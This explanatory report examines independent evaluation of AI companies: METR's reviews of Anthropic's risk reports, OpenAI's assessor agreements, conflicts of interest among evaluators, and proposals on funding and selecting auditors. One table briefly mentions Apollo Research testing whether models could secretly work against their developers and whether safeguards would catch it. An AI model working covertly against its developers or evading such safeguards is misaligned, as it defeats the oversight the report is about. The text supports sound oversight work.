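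METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had considered only Anthropic's evidence. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. METR recommended larger surveys with better questions, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give an earlier warning of progress.

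If METR had published only a verdict, readers would have learned that an independent assessor agreed with Anthropic, and they might have trusted the company's next report more than it deserved. An assessor should therefore judge the evidence separately from the conclusion. The review also came about three months after customers began using Opus 4.6, too late to affect its release.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* anticipates the corrections Anthropic planned to make. It also notes that the company's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests of AI research. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

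### How fast is Anthropic moving?

METR had much more access for its next assessment of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure.

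The access allowed METR to discount some impressive claims. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR could also compare what Anthropic said in public with what it said in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that a factor above two was plausible. METR used figures in that version to calculate that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers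 more than "less than two". Both statements could be true, but the public one sounded more reassuring, and testing the model could not have revealed the difference.

Readers could not check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

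This is a reasonable safety argument, but a company could use it to withhold almost any evidence about how quickly AI is advancing. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a redacted report and giving the board, and in some cases a regulator, the full one. A second assessor with the same access could also check the first one's reasoning.

The finding could also help Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that it is progressing twice as fast. Leicht argued that alarming test results can also work as advertisements. There is no sign that this influenced METR, but a finding that sounds worrying may still be welcome to the company.

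On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement nearly four months after 15 July, which is a long delay for a threshold meant to give early warning.

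### The September promises

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Amodei wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries the Reuters investigation in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications because they feared evaluators could take secrets to a competitor. One of them said that talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

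Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but did not want to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

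A week later Anthropic announced its terms with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

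Only METR has this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once SecureBio had finished reviewing a chapter of the August Risk Report. SecureBio is therefore reviewing a company that will later decide whether to move it to a higher tier.

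### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi quotes the terms that OpenAI and Apollo Research published:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
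| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including what existing tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

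The publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

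Critics mainly complain that this is not what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before the two discuss anything of substance. Von Arx thinks such conversations matter because employees can point out what assessors have overlooked.

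thezvi welcomes the agreements and calls the assessors good choices, but adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI also acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. An eight-week follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closer to what thezvi wants, because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

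OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was providing deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord.

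Even if all of this is true, the published terms do not give assessors the employee-like access in the pledge. An ordinary employee reads internal messages every day and does not need the company's permission to talk to a colleague. The agreements do go further than earlier tests of a model through prompts, and OpenAI may extend them.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October. They had worked closely on the METR report about Hugging Face. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The justification remains in dispute. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access during his last week, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. All three think the new arrangement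 makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

The dismissed OpenAI staff know the company from the inside, but they also have a personal grievance against it. If they did break a reasonable confidentiality rule, OpenAI was entitled to act, but thezvi points out that the dismissals may discourage others from speaking to assessors. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an assessor would reduce that risk and make later disputes easier to judge.

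### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations that includes METR, wrote the AEF-1 standard partly to protect evaluators' independence. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest and complete a checklist, which includes whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

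Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's members are independent. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies, a friendly charity and an environmental inspector had the same relationship. After people involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1, he published a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which lists what he sees as loopholes in the standard.

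His first objection concerns recent and future employment. The checklist covers only jobs held at the same time, while the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months. One person on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer on the checklist was "No". Another METR researcher had left OpenAI before he worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI.

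A second gap concerns competitors' stakes in evaluators. AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling the organisation that evaluates it, but does not expressly bar the developer's competitor from doing so. The evaluator would still have to disclose any shares the competitor owned. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire or still holds the stake. American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines have a stricter rule. Someone with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but cannot vote on the relevant recommendations.

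He also objects that an evaluator's donors can own undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 doesn't address future access. An evaluator that expects not to be invited back after a harsh report has a reason to soften its findings, whatever it writes on the checklist. Anthropic's tiers are a concrete example of this concern.

METR can reply that it does more than fill in the checklist, since Bak-Coleman found the job talks through its own published disclosures. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks such an outsider often would. He expects people to tell him that donors have moved their shares to charities and former employees have sold theirs, but he considers this beside the point because public trust depends on the overall structure as well as on individual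 behaviour.

His examples show close ties, but they don't show that those ties changed any findings. METR has published conclusions that Anthropic probably didn't welcome, such as its verdict on the February Risk Report. The ties could also lead evaluators to overstate dangers, since a charity that worries about human extinction may be more willing to fund evaluators who find them. Either way, readers could better judge the results if they knew about the ties.

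Most of the loopholes would be easy to close. AEF-1 could ask about jobs and job offers over several years, extend its rule on control to competitors, and require information about donors' investments. Disclosure would be wiser than a ban on former employees, because few other people know how frontier companies train their models. But no disclosure rule can address evaluators' fear of losing access. The law or a contract lasting several years would need to guarantee them access that a company cannot withdraw after a bad report.

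### Who pays?

Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms, is the standard warning about paid auditors. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved Enron accounts that hid enormous debts. Enron went bankrupt in 2001, and in 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff had shredded documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

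Even an honest assessor can feel this pressure. Suppose a firm earns $3 million a year from an AI company and hopes to keep the contract for ten years, and that a harsh report would raise the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points. The harsh report then costs the firm an expected $6 million. If a soft report has only a 5% chance of being exposed, exposure would have to cost the firm more than $120 million before the harsh report became the cheaper choice. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why concern for its reputation may not be enough to keep an assessor honest when failures are hard to detect.

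After Enron, Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors but tightened the rules in 2002. It created a public board to inspect auditors, banned them from selling many other services to companies they audit, and put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They would also require disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. The ban on other services would be relevant to consulting firms such as Accenture, which both evaluate AI and help businesses adopt it.

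METR is funded by donations and takes no compensation for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it access and tokens. Taking no compensation removes the simplest conflict of interest, but METR still depends on its donors. It also uses the companies' tokens for its own research and engineering, so losing a company's goodwill could affect more than its assessments.

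Governments can pay assessors out of taxes, as Britain does with AISI. The money then does not depend on any company or donor, but ministers can change the remit, and AISI still needs the companies' cooperation. Alternatively, all developers could pay into a common fund, which a separate body would use to hire assessors and assign them to companies. A company could not then punish a harsh assessor by taking its money elsewhere. That body would need protection from the industry, and the scheme would probably require a law, since companies that dislike their assessor could otherwise leave.

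### Who chooses?

Assessors' independence depends on who selects them at least as much as on who pays. The main rules and proposals give the following answers:

| Rule | What it asks for | Who chooses the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and hire one every year to audit their compliance | The developer |
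| EU Code of Practice | Signatories must ensure that qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models | The developer |
| White House Accord | Companies promise independent assessments of their safety controls | In practice the developer, as when OpenAI picked its four |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies and get some protection in lawsuits | The developer, from bodies approved by the state's attorney general |
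| California AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | AI auditors would have to register with the state, and the public could report misconduct | Whoever commissions the audit |

The Illinois law is the firmest of these on audits, but the text quoted by Charnock and colleagues requires an audit of compliance with the section on frameworks. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass, because the auditor would not judge whether its promises were good enough. The EU's code applies to companies that sign it, and covers model evaluations more than audits of a whole company. The White House Accord is voluntary, and RBC-Ukraine notes that it gives no clear instructions for carrying out the assessments. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter demanding full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation by the companies.

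California's SB 813 would limit companies to approved certifiers. This would exclude the worst certifiers, but the rest would still compete for companies' business. The state's AB 1405 would make it easier to hold bad auditors to account, but it would not change who hires them.

Banks and nuclear plants in the United States cannot choose their government inspectors or dismiss them after a critical report. An AI regulator with the same power would first need enough people who understand frontier systems. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because they do not want to rely on governments alone for the necessary expertise and agility. The two approaches could work together if a public agency assigned each company an auditor from an accredited list. Illinois could try this with few changes to its law, which already requires large developers to retain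 an auditor every year.
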